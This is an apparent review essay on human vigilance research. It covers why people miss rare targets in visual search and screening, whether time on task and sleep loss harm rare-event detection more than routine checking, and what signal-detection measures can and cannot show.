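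People may miss very rare targets much more often than less rare ones. *Airport Scanner* is a phone game in which players search simulated luggage for 78 kinds of contraband. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The data cover millions of searches, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Some of the gap may exist because the rarest items were different objects that were harder to recognise. Still, a common fault and a very rare one may need separate miss rates, even when the same person looks for both.

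### When to report and when to stop

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity affects two separate decisions. In their multiple-decision model, a search goes like this:

1. The searcher attends to an item and weighs the evidence that it is a target.
2. If the evidence exceeds a decision criterion, she reports a target and the search ends.
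3. If it doesn't, she rejects the item and moves on to another.
4. If she reaches her quitting threshold before any item passes, she answers that no target is present.

When targets are rare, a searcher needs more evidence before reporting one and stops looking sooner. Suppose that when targets are common, she inspects 95% of them and recognises 95% of those she inspects. She will miss about 10%. If rarity lowers these figures to 75% and 85%, she will miss about 36%. Of every 100 targets, she will never inspect 25 and will inspect but dismiss about 11.

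People answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, but this does not seem to be because any answer becomes fast and careless when given often enough. When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of their simulated bags, people answered "present" almost every time, but those answers did not get faster. False alarms rose, which is consistent with people demanding less evidence before answering "present", and sensitivity did not vary with prevalence. A single overall criterion could explain the changes in hits and false alarms, but not the change in how long people searched before giving up.

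Eye-tracking studies show that people miss some targets because they never look at them, and others because they look but don't recognize them. Searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. They are also more likely to look straight at a rare target and reject it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to incomplete searches, in which people never look at the target.

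The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people usually find targets. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters secretly inserted targets partway through a search. When the targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds sooner, or 25% faster, than in a control experiment without these insertions. An inspector who usually finds obvious faults quickly may therefore stop too soon to find a subtle one.

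The model leaves out guessing, which people probably do. Someone who has finished searching and is still unsure may answer according to how often targets have appeared so far. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that this happens mainly when the task requires an answer for every display. In its experiments, people searched continuously and responded only when they saw a target, and the target rate had no effect on false alarms. If that is right, a checklist that requires an answer for every item may encourage people to guess the usual answer.

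### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often saw the rare target, but only after they had started to press the "absent" key. They let half of their participants reverse the previous answer by pressing another key during the next display. Before corrections were counted, this group missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the group that couldn't make corrections. After corrections were counted, it missed 10%, and prevalence no longer had a significant effect. Nearly all the corrections (94%) were of misses.

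The response times also suggested that people knew about some of their mistakes. People in the group that couldn't make corrections answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before, although nobody had told them they were wrong. The stable d′ and rising c in the data don't rule out pressing "absent" out of habit as an explanation, because it reduces both hits and false alarms, as greater caution does.

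Later work supports the explanation for some tasks. Wolfe's group found a prevalence effect in a very simple search for a T among Ls when people chose between two answers. The effect disappeared when they had to choose among four, probably because they could no longer press one key automatically. But in searches of simulated baggage, where targets are harder to recognise, many of the extra misses remained even when people could correct their answers. In experiments published in 2007, the group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have waited before they began to search, or might not have slowed down enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in the 2007 series, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones,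 but they also increased false alarms.

The eye-tracking evidence is harder for Fleck and Mitroff to explain, because a person can't correct a miss by remembering a target she never looked at. Hasty responses probably account for many misses when displays are easy to search and people answer quickly, but for fewer when the search is difficult. Fleck and Mitroff did not expect their explanation to apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They doubted that rarity was much of a problem in radiology, and cited a 2003 laboratory study in which it had no significant effect on accuracy. However, a 2008 reanalysis of that study's data found changes in the readers' confidence that were consistent with a shift in criterion.

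### Airport officers and mammography readers

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new officers over five blocks of simulated bags. Targets appeared in half the bags in the fourth block and in 5% or fewer in the others. The officers detected a larger share of the targets in the fourth block, although they had already completed three blocks and any tiredness should have lowered detection. But they also received feedback in that block, so the higher prevalence may not be the only reason they did better.

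In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 real mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the screening workload of a practice with 14 experienced radiologists. Over the nine months of the study, this raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case was read by one radiologist, and none of them reported recognising a case as planted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence of cancer was 50%.

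The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The laboratory readers also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though this difference was not statistically significant.

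The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but their attention may have differed in other ways. If only the criterion had changed, d′ would be the same in both settings, but the published rates give about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cases, this gap could easily be due to chance, but attention or working conditions may have differed as well as caution.

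Fatigue could have been one of those differences. The laboratory readers worked through 100 cases in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers, so a long sitting did not cancel the advantage of higher prevalence. Evans and colleagues do not report how long the clinic readers had been working when they reached a planted case. Their results are good evidence that experts in ordinary screening miss many cancers they are able to see, but the results can't establish how many of those cancers the experts missed because they were tired.

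### Separating rarity from fatigue

Rarity may also cause misses by making people lose concentration. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search online for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, prevalence did little to help predict misses once mind wandering was taken into account.

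Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect. Even that may overstate its role. People in the low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering after displays that contained a target, but not after empty ones. If long runs of empty displays had bored them, the difference should have appeared after empty displays too. Perhaps people judged their concentration partly by whether they had just found a target. Mind wandering also made correct "absent" answers slower, whereas rarity made them faster, so mind wandering can't explain why people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

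If rarity makes minds wander, its effect will be hard to separate from that of a long watch, which also increases lapses in attention. Craig proposed that detections may also fall during a first session because people are learning how rare targets are.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 30% of rare targets and 7% of common ones when only the frequency of the target changed. Inspectors on a night shift could therefore miss rare faults at the same rate without fatigue being the cause. To attribute the misses to fatigue, a study would have to show that the same inspectors miss fewer rare faults when they are rested, with the faults just as rare and the inspectors equally aware of how rare they are.

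## Does time on task harm rare-event detection more than frequent checking?

The most direct test of this question is *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021). In it, 21 students looked for the same event on the same screen for about 30 minutes when it was common and about 30 minutes when it was rare. As time went on, they missed more targets when targets were rare and fewer when they were common.

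### Common and rare targets on one display

Students watched dots move along visible paths from two corners of the screen toward a circle in the middle. Each path turned at a right angle just before the circle, and normal dots followed the turn. A target dot kept going straight, and the student had to press a button before it hit the circle. The dots were red or green, and only one colour mattered in each 110-second block.

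Each student did 15 blocks with common targets and 15 with rare ones. The researchers varied which condition came first.

| | Common targets | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets among the 32 relevant dots in a block | 16 (50%) | 2 (6%) |
| Average time between targets | 7 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Targets missed in the first block | 29% | 40% |
| Targets missed later | About 17% after the first five blocks | Up to 76% by the last block |
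| Response times over the session | Faster | Slower |

The gap between the two miss rates grew from 11 percentage points in the first block to about 59 in the last. From the fourth block onward, the data were more than three times as likely if the conditions really differed as if they didn't.

The exact figures for rare targets are unreliable because the 21 students saw only 42 of these targets in total in any one block. If those 42 observations are independent, the rise from 40% to 76% has a standard error of about 10 points. The rise is very unlikely to be entirely due to chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 56 points.

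Practice probably explains why the students improved with common targets over the first five blocks. It may also have hidden some fatigue, so the improvement doesn't prove that time on task left frequent checking unharmed. The last ten blocks are better evidence. For about 18 minutes, the students missed a steady 17% or so of common targets, while their misses of rare targets kept rising. Practice could have offset fatigue with common targets, but it would be a coincidence if the two effects stayed equal for that long.

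Expectations are a more serious problem. Everyone practised with common targets before the experiment, and some students then did all 15 common-target blocks before the rare condition. They would have started that condition expecting far more targets than they got. Some of the rise in misses may therefore come from learning that targets were now rare, as in Craig's account of the vigilance decrement, rather than from fatigue. A rest should undo only the fatigue, but Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues did not retest the students after one.

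The students also had only about 410 milliseconds to respond, the time a target took to travel from the turn to the circle. A later press counted as a miss. Suppose a student's presses take 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60. About 16% will be too late, but if the average slows to 450 milliseconds, about 75% will be too late. Slowing by a tenth of a second could therefore produce a change as large as the one in the experiment, even if the student noticed every target. The same slowing would not make an operator miss a warning that allows ten seconds to respond.

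Slower responses probably contributed, because neither of the other explanations could plausibly account for the drop alone. For lapses alone to cut detection from 60% to 24%, the students would have to have been inattentive about 60% of the time by the end. For a stricter criterion alone to cut it that much, c would have to have risen by nearly a full unit, more than twice the rise expected at the pace Skinner and colleagues found when people had to judge every image. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues give only a total for false alarms, about 66 per student, so we can't tell from their results how much each cause contributed.

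The experiment also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The original article reported that the brain's information about a dot's distance from the circle faded more over time when targets were rare. That evidence is now much weaker because, as Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich explain in *Correction*, they had trained and tested their computer models on different moments of the same dot's movement, which can make the models look more accurate than they are. After they fixed this, the greater fading with rare targets remained in only one 80-millisecond window. Their accuracy in predicting misses from the recordings fell from as much as 85% to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The error did not affect the miss rates or response times.

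### Other comparisons of target frequency

The six-disk experiment in Baddeley and Colquhoun's *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (1969) covered a wider range of frequencies. People looked for a disk slightly larger than the rest. A separate group watched for 40 minutes at each of five levels, with targets in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of displays. At one display every two seconds, the rarest condition had 24 targets and the most common had 432.

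When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that frequency affected the criterion, which is how readily people report a target, and not the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Klein and Feltmate describe the criterion as moving "from liberal to conservative" as targets became more common. This appears to be a slip, since they also say that hits and false alarms both rose, which fits people becoming readier to report.

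The relevant measure of fatigue is the change over time. The criterion shifted more where targets were rarer, but this asymmetry was much smaller than in the experiment with moving dots. It also comes from comparing different people, because each group saw only one target frequency.

In a 2025 experiment, Skinner and colleagues asked 56 people to report images that stayed on screen slightly too long. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and each person did the task at all three frequencies. Detection declined over time, and Skinner and colleagues concluded that modest changes in target frequency made little difference to the decline. But all three conditions were closer to watching for occasional events than to frequent checking, since at least 80% of the images needed no response. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues compared frequencies that differed by a factor of eight. An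 effect of frequency could easily appear across that range but not when the frequency only doubles.

Alternatively, detection may hold up until targets become rarer than some threshold. Behaviorist Book Club, a website about behaviour analysis, reproduces the abstract of an experiment with six-hour watches. Detection stayed constant when signals came 40, 20 or 10 times an hour, but fell markedly when they came 7 or 4 times an hour. It also fell when signals stayed at 10 an hour but the experimenters varied the chance of an electric shock for missing one, so the consequences of a miss seem to matter too. The site lists the experiment as a single-case design, which follows a few individuals, so the threshold may not apply to other people.

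The result from the six-hour watch doesn't apply to other tasks. The rare targets among the moving dots appeared about 65 times an hour, more than six times the rate at which people in the six-hour watch held steady, but detection still declined within half an hour. Predicting the decline from the number of targets an hour also requires knowing how many other events the observer has to examine and how quickly she must respond.

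### Practised targets

Watching and checking differ in more than frequency. A person working through a checklist also knows what to look for, and the same reading always calls for the same response. With enough practice, this consistency may keep detection from declining with time on task, even when targets are rare.

Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, distinguish two ways of processing information. Controlled processing is slow, takes effort and handles one thing at a time. Automatic processing is fast and takes little effort, but develops only through long and consistent practice. In a consistent search, a person might always look for digits among letters. In a varied search, a letter that is a target on one trial may be a distractor on the next.

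Consistent practice can greatly reduce the time that each extra item adds to a search. In one search for words that belonged to particular categories, each extra category people had to keep in mind initially added 92 milliseconds to their response time, but only 2 milliseconds after consistent practice. In a varied search for memorised characters, each extra item still added 36.0 milliseconds during days 26 to 30 of practice, compared with 36.8 during the first five days.

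If a long watch mainly reduces people's capacity for effortful processing, it should harm varied searches much more than consistent ones. Fisk and Schneider (1981) tested this in *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention* and found a significant decrement only when the task required effortful processing. Schneider and colleagues report sensitivity over a 50-minute session as A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect detection. A′ fell from 0.91 to 0.81 in the varied search. In the consistent search it fell only slightly, to 0.84, and the drop was not statistically significant.

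Part of the larger drop may reflect caution, since A′ can also fall when only the criterion changes. The effects of alcohol give the general idea some indirect support, because alcohol also reduces mental capacity and the theory predicts the same pattern for it as for fatigue. At a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, detection fell by 2.2% in a consistent search and by 9.6% in a varied one.

A fault that an inspector has learned to recognise over thousands of examples might therefore remain easy to detect late in a shift, even if it is rare at work. Such training can't help with an anomaly whose form nobody knows in advance, because inspectors have nothing consistent to practise. Practice can even make an unfamiliar target harder to find. In one experiment, people learned to find letters from the first half of the alphabet among letters from the second half. When the researchers swapped the two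 sets, the hit rate fell below that of beginners, and people needed 2,400 trials to reach the level they had originally reached after 900.

### Regular timing and required answers

Routine checks also come at expected moments. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found that observers detect more signals when the intervals between them are regular. Helton and colleagues (2005), in *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance*, used this effect to challenge mindlessness theory. An observer who had stopped engaging with the task, as the theory proposes, should benefit little from a regular schedule, because using it requires keeping track of when the last signal came.

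If regular timing helps as much at the start of a watch as at the end, the benefit is still a good reason to prefer predictable checks, but it isn't evidence that they resist fatigue.

Evidence from tasks that require frequent responses is more direct and less reassuring about routine checking. Grier et al. compared a task in which people pressed a button for rare signals with one in which they pressed for every harmless event and held back when a signal came. Detection declined in both, and people found the two tasks equally demanding and stressful. Constant responding did not protect people from the decline, either in this study or in the experiment by Skinner and colleagues, where they had to judge every image.

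Simple, expected responses can get worse with time on task, along with rare-event detection. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people pressed a button whenever a light flashed while they also watched a clock for double steps. Over the session, they responded more slowly to the flashes and detected fewer double steps. Response speed and detections are measured in different units, so the result can't show which task suffered more.

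### When caution helps and when it hurts

The same rise in criterion can improve performance on one job and worsen it on another, depending on how common faults are. Suppose an inspector has a d′ of 2 and her criterion rises from 0.5 to 1.0 during a work shift. Her hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and her false alarm rate falls from 6.7% to 2.3%. She examines 1,000 items at each criterion, first in a factory where faults are rare and then in one where half the items are faulty.

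| Faults in 1,000 items | Criterion | Faults missed | False alarms | Items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 66 | 93.1% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 23 | 97.2% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 154 | 33 | 81% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 250 | 11 | 74% |

When faults are rare, the stricter criterion leads the inspector to raise about 43 fewer false alarms but miss two more faults. Her overall accuracy rises even though she now misses half the faults. A manager who tracked only the share of correct decisions would think she was improving. When half the items are faulty, the same shift adds 96 missed faults and prevents only 22 false alarms, so her accuracy falls and the problem is obvious.

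The hit rate falls from 69% to 50% in both factories, although the consequences differ. An equal shift in the criterion from the same starting point therefore lowers the share of faults caught by the same amount, whether faults are rare or common. For that share to fall more when faults are rare, the criterion has to move further, as Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest it does, or something else has to change as well.

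The criterion could plausibly move further in the first factory. If an inspector learns to be right as often as possible, her best criterion is about 2.3 there but 0 in the second factory, so she has a reason to become stricter only in the first.

### Testing for a difference in decline

A statistical test for asymmetric degradation has to compare the change on one task with the change on the other. In the moving-dots experiment, misses rose by 36 points with rare targets and fell by about 12 with common ones, a difference of about 48 points.

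To show that time on task harms rare-event detection more than frequent checking, a study has to test the difference between the two declines. A significant decline on one task and a non-significant decline on the other isn't enough. Suppose detection falls by 10 points when targets are rare and by 5 when they are common, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first decline is significant, but the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance. The figures for Fisk and Schneider's 50-minute session have this weakness. They show a significant drop in one search and a non-significant drop in the other, and the final scores were only 0.03 apart.

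Rare targets make this harder to test because there are few of them to count. A longer watch would supply more targets but would also change the amount of fatigue, so adding participants is a better solution.

Even a precise test can mislead if one task is so easy that scores have little room to fall. Suppose time on task lowers performance on two tasks by the same 0.4 on the z scale. Someone who began at 60% would fall to about 44%, while someone who began at 99.5% would fall to about 98.5%. In percentage points, the drop looks about 16 times as large on the harder task.

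An experiment by Temple and colleagues, cited by Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues, largely avoids the problem because detection rates in its two conditions were similar at the start. Over 10 minutes, detection fell from 97% to 93% for high-contrast targets and from 95% to 83% for low-contrast targets. The decline for low-contrast targets was larger on both scales, at three times the size in percentage points and about 1.7 times the size in z values.

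Poor performance can hide a decline too, because a hit rate near zero can't fall much further. With a d′ of 2, a rise in c from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers the hit rate by 19 points, from 50% to 31%. The same rise from 2.0 to 2.5 lowers it by only 9 points, from 16% to 7%. If rare targets make people very cautious from the start, any added effect of fatigue may look deceptively small.

The choice between c and β matters in the same way. *Vigilance and Signal Detection Theory* (See et al., 1997) compared five measures of the criterion, including these two. When d′ is 2, a rise in c from 0 to 0.5 raises β from 1.0 to 2.7, while a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 raises it from 7.4 to 20.1. The two shifts are equal in c, but the second is more than seven times as large in β. An experimenter who used β could conclude that rare targets had caused a much larger shift, when people in that condition had only been more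 cautious to begin with. Klein and Feltmate appear to have used c for Baddeley and Colquhoun's data, so this probably doesn't explain the greater shift at low frequencies.

The choice of sensitivity measure also affects the results. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) describes an attempt to replicate the online word experiment by Thomson, Besner and Smilek. The original results replicated with corrected signal detection measures, but not with the traditional ones.

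When performance falls on one task and rises on the other, the asymmetry doesn't depend on the scale, because any measure that gives higher scores to higher hit rates will show the same fall and rise. With the moving dots, the students' hit rates, converted to z values, fell by about 0.96 for rare targets and rose by about 0.40 for common ones, so a ceiling or the choice of units can't have created the asymmetry.

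## Does sleep loss harm responses to the unexpected more than routine tasks?

Someone who has missed a night's sleep is already impaired when a watch begins, so time-on-task experiments can't establish the effects of sleep loss. Two reviews of sleep-loss research support different answers. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, argued that sleepless people can still reason by familiar rules but cope badly when events change unexpectedly. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, found the largest losses on very simple tests, where only the timing of the next signal is uncertain.

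### A business game and a reasoning test

In 2000, most researchers believed that sleep loss mainly harmed dull tasks, because people who found a task interesting made an extra effort and performed normally. Horne had reported in 1988 that sleep loss had little effect on reading comprehension, IQ test scores and decision making until the second night without sleep. Harrison and Horne kept this view for tasks that people can solve by logic or known rules, but rejected it for tasks that require people to take in new information and abandon a plan that has stopped working.

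Their main evidence came from Masterplanner, a business game for training managers. In *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999), ten trained volunteers each went through two 36-hour trials, one with sleep and one without. They promoted an imaginary product in one-hour sessions, starting each one with the results of their last decisions. The game got harder as the market filled up, and earlier strategies stopped working.

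After 32 to 36 hours awake, the players kept returning to their old strategies and went bankrupt or nearly did, whereas when they had slept, they were still doing well at that point. Sleep loss did not affect their scores on a critical reasoning test, which also required understanding a lot of complicated written material. Apparently they could still understand the information in the game but could not use it to change their strategies.

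Ten people is a small group, and the two tasks are hard to compare. A poor decision in the game leaves the player in a worse position for the next one, so a slight loss of judgement can end in bankruptcy, whereas a wrong answer on a reasoning test doesn't make the next question harder. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how mistakes build up in the game.

Harrison and Horne also describe a gambling task in which people made 120 choices from four packs of cards. Rested players learned to avoid the packs that lost money overall. Sleep-deprived players kept choosing them despite heavy losses, and were slow to switch even after the experimenters changed the packs partway through. Trainee anaesthetists who had slept for at most half an hour while on call did worse at original thinking but not at complex logical tasks. An older study found almost the reverse in anaesthetists after a night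 on call, who had no difficulty monitoring vital signs in a simulated operation but did worse on a grammatical reasoning test with fixed rules.

Sleep loss may impair routine checking even if Harrison and Horne are right. They thought rule-based tasks held up partly because people found them interesting, and warned that a task repeated many times can become dull and therefore vulnerable. The checklist a driver completes every morning is rule-based, but probably not very interesting to the driver.

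### Rules that change without warning

Later experiments used tasks that were easier to measure than the business game. In *Feedback Blunting*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 26 adults to stay awake for 62 hours or to sleep normally. Participants learned from feedback which items on a screen required a response and which did not. The researchers then swapped the two sets.

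Sleep-deprived people had trouble adapting to the swap. Their skin also reacted less to the feedback, which suggests that being right or wrong affected them less. Whitney and colleagues called this "feedback blunting".

Few people work after 62 hours awake, but a later experiment with 19 adults found a similar problem after 30.5 hours. The researchers first told participants which items required a response. Participants then had to learn which items in a new set required one. Finally, the rule reversed without warning. The researchers concluded that general sleepiness, reduced working memory, poor initial learning and lapses of attention could not fully explain the sleep-deprived participants' trouble with the reversal. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a study in which only 11 participants had gone without sleep.

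Lapses are the most obvious alternative explanation, because people can't learn from feedback they didn't take in. Another experiment imitated lapses in rested people by hiding the items, the feedback or each in turn on some trials. None of these conditions reproduced the effects of sleep loss. This makes lapses less likely to be the whole explanation, but a hidden item is not quite the same as a lapse, because a rested person knows she has missed something and can be more careful next time, while a drowsy person may not notice.

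*Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people made poorer use of negative feedback after only eight hours of sleep deprivation. It suggests that reduced attention may partly explain how sleep loss leads to bad decisions.

The reversal experiments may reflect a narrower problem than harm to all flexible or demanding thought. Tucker, Whitney and colleagues separated several tests of such thinking into their components. Sleep loss did not significantly affect how efficiently people searched their working memory or how well they resisted interference from earlier material, but it did affect simpler components of the same tests. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* proposes that sleep-deprived people have difficulty connecting a choice with its outcome. This would explain why the Masterplanner players repeated decisions that no longer worked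 while their reasoning scores held steady.

Most tired workers have had some sleep, but too little. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, people on shortened sleep still responded to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback from several trials. Partial sleep loss may therefore blunt responses to feedback more selectively than total sleep loss does.

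All these experiments test how people respond to new evidence after they receive it. They are relevant to an operator who sees an odd reading and carries on as before, but less relevant to one who never notices the reading. Participants were also told when they were wrong, whereas an operator who misses a fault may not find out until much later.

### Impairment by type of test

Lim and Dinges combined results from 70 articles on sleep loss of up to 48 hours, with 1,533 participants in all. They expressed each loss of performance in standard deviations to compare tests that used different units. A value of 0.5 means the average score worsened by half a standard deviation.

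| Kind of test | Measure | Average loss | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (reacting to one kind of signal) | Lapses | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| | Speed | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Working memory (keeping a few items in mind) | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| | Speed | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.70 |
| Complex attention (such as choosing or withholding a response) | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
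| | Speed | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| Short-term memory (learning longer lists or passages) | Recall | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.65 |
| | Recognition | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.62 |
| Processing speed (repeating a practised operation) | Speed | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| | Accuracy | 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
| Reasoning (such as logic problems) | Accuracy | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |

Sleep loss increased lapses on simple attention tests about six times as much as it lowered performance on reasoning tests, where the effect may have been zero. This is consistent with Harrison and Horne's view of reasoning, since the reasoning tests included the kinds of logic test they expected people to still do well on after sleep loss. The result doesn't test their main claim, because Lim and Dinges left out studies of realistic decision making, whose outcomes were too different to average sensibly.

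The two reviews do disagree about simple attention. Harrison and Horne suspected that simple tests were sensitive to sleep loss mostly because they were monotonous. They noted that sleep-deprived people can perform normally on such tests if experimenters pay them, tell them how they are doing or present the signals faster. Lim and Dinges regarded the loss of attention as the basic effect of sleep deprivation, and the one people can least compensate for.

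The ranking in the table has weaknesses. Noisy tests produce smaller standardised losses, and Lim and Dinges did not correct for this. They also could not account for test length, because many articles didn't report it. Averages can also conceal disagreement, and a few individual reasoning results were losses of around 0.9 to 1.2. An earlier meta-analysis by Pilcher and Huffcutt found that simple tasks suffered more than complex ones after short periods without sleep, but less after about 45 hours or more. The ranking may therefore apply only to the first night or two.

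Comparing different tests in the same people avoids some of these problems. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* did this and also found larger effects on sustained attention than on working memory and related skills, so the attention result doesn't seem to depend on comparing different groups of people. Sleep loss did not harm working memory performance more when the task was harder.

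### The psychomotor vigilance test

Many of the simple attention results come from the psychomotor vigilance test, in which people press a button as soon as a timer starts. Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges describe the usual version in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*. The timer starts after an unpredictable wait of 2 to 10 seconds, and pressing the button stops it and shows the reaction time. Pressing too early brings up a warning. The person makes about 90 responses in ten minutes.

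The test is sensitive partly because it is so simple. People reach their best performance within one to three attempts, so practice can't hide much of the effect of sleep loss, and no strategy can make up for poor attention. The signals come at unpredictable intervals, so people can't rest between them and rouse themselves just in time for the next one. The timer also records even small delays.

Sleep loss makes performance on such tests slower and more erratic. Dorrian and colleagues trace this idea to an early experiment in which four people stayed awake for 48 to 65 hours. The participants could still respond at their normal speed, but they paused more and more often. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing sensitivity of the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) to sleep loss*, likewise attribute the effects of sleep loss to variation in how well people stay alert. Researchers count responses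 slower than a set limit as lapses, and one short version of the test uses a limit of 355 milliseconds. A lapse may mean that the person briefly stopped processing the display, or only that they responded slowly.

How much harm a lapse in attention does depends on the task. Suppose a tired person stops paying attention for four seconds. If she is working through a checklist at her own pace, she may lose only those four seconds, because the next item will still be there. But she may completely miss a warning that appears for two seconds. This is consistent with the fairly small loss of accuracy on processing-speed tests, which people mostly do at their own pace. However, those tests also consist of well-practised operations, which may be another reason the loss is small.

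Despite its name, the psychomotor vigilance test measures responses to frequent signals rather than the detection of rare events. A signal appears about once every seven seconds, always looks the same and always requires a response. Dorrian and colleagues favour this rate because long tests with few signals bore people and reduce their motivation, which makes the effect of sleep loss harder to isolate. In these respects the test is more like a checklist than a night watch, and only its unpredictable timing clearly resembles a watch. Its results show that sleep loss can greatly harm performance even when signals are frequent, but not whether rarity makes the harm worse.

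Boredom can't easily explain the whole effect either. The test is short and shows people their reaction time after every response, one of the remedies Harrison and Horne mention, yet sleep-deprived people still do badly on it. Money or faster signals might help more, but someone who performs normally only with extra encouragement from an experimenter is still a risk on an ordinary night shift.

Results from people with relevant training are less consistent. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* reviews nine studies of monotonous tasks, with 117 participants. After one night of restricted sleep, US marines did significantly worse on a visual vigilance task but not on a test in which they chose among four responses. It looks as if sleep loss harmed responses to the unexpected more than routine performance, but this doesn't prove that the two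 effects differ.

Two other groups in the review showed no significant decline on monotonous versions of their own work. Infantrymen stayed vigilant in a shooting task after six nights with only four hours for sleep. Oil-refinery operators ran a simulated distillation process about as well as usual after a night of about three and a half hours' sleep. Familiarity with the work may have helped, or the studies may have been too small to detect a moderate decline. Both groups also had shortened sleep, which is milder than the total sleep loss in the meta-analysis.

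### Searching for targets after a night awake

In *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, 23 people looked for faces or houses, once when rested and once after sleep deprivation. Their hit rate fell from 91% when rested to 75% after sleep deprivation, while their false alarm rate hardly changed, from 4.1% to 5.0%.

Those averages correspond to a fall in sensitivity (d′) from about 3.1 to 2.3 and a rise in the criterion (c) from about 0.2 to 0.5. Lapses in attention could produce much the same result. If people ignored the display 17% of the time, their hit rate would fall to 75%. Their false alarm rate would also fall, to about 3.4%, but the difference between that and the observed rate could be due to chance.

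Baggage searches are closer to real inspection work. In *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task*, Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues (2008) had 24 volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage, a quarter of which contained a threat. Night work and sleep loss made the volunteers less accurate at detecting threats.

Over the whole study, however, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rose, and people answered faster. The volunteers came to report threats more readily, perhaps because they had got used to the task. Observers usually become more cautious during a long watch.

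In a second study with simulated luggage, 36 people stayed awake for 34 hours. They searched bags and took a three-minute psychomotor vigilance test every two hours. When they had more lapses on the test, they were also worse at detecting threats. The researchers sorted the sessions into good, medium and poor using cutoffs of 11 and 20 lapses. They chose the cutoffs that best separated the detection scores, so the cutoffs may not work as well for other people.

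The same loss of alertness could plausibly have affected both tasks. But performance on both got worse with hours awake and at certain times of day, so it would have risen and fallen together even if sleep loss affected the tasks in different ways. A′, the measure of detection, can fall when only the response criterion changes.

People could also pass a test of reaction speed before they are fit for work. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then slept for up to three hours. Afterwards, they were still more likely than usual to respond too early or when they should have held back, even though at least some measures of their reaction time had recovered. All the measures returned to normal after a night with eight hours in bed.

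Neither luggage study tested rare targets. One bag in four contained a threat, a far higher rate than in the rare-target condition of the moving-dots experiment, let alone in breast screening. The volunteers therefore had no reason to become as reluctant to report a target as people who almost never find one.

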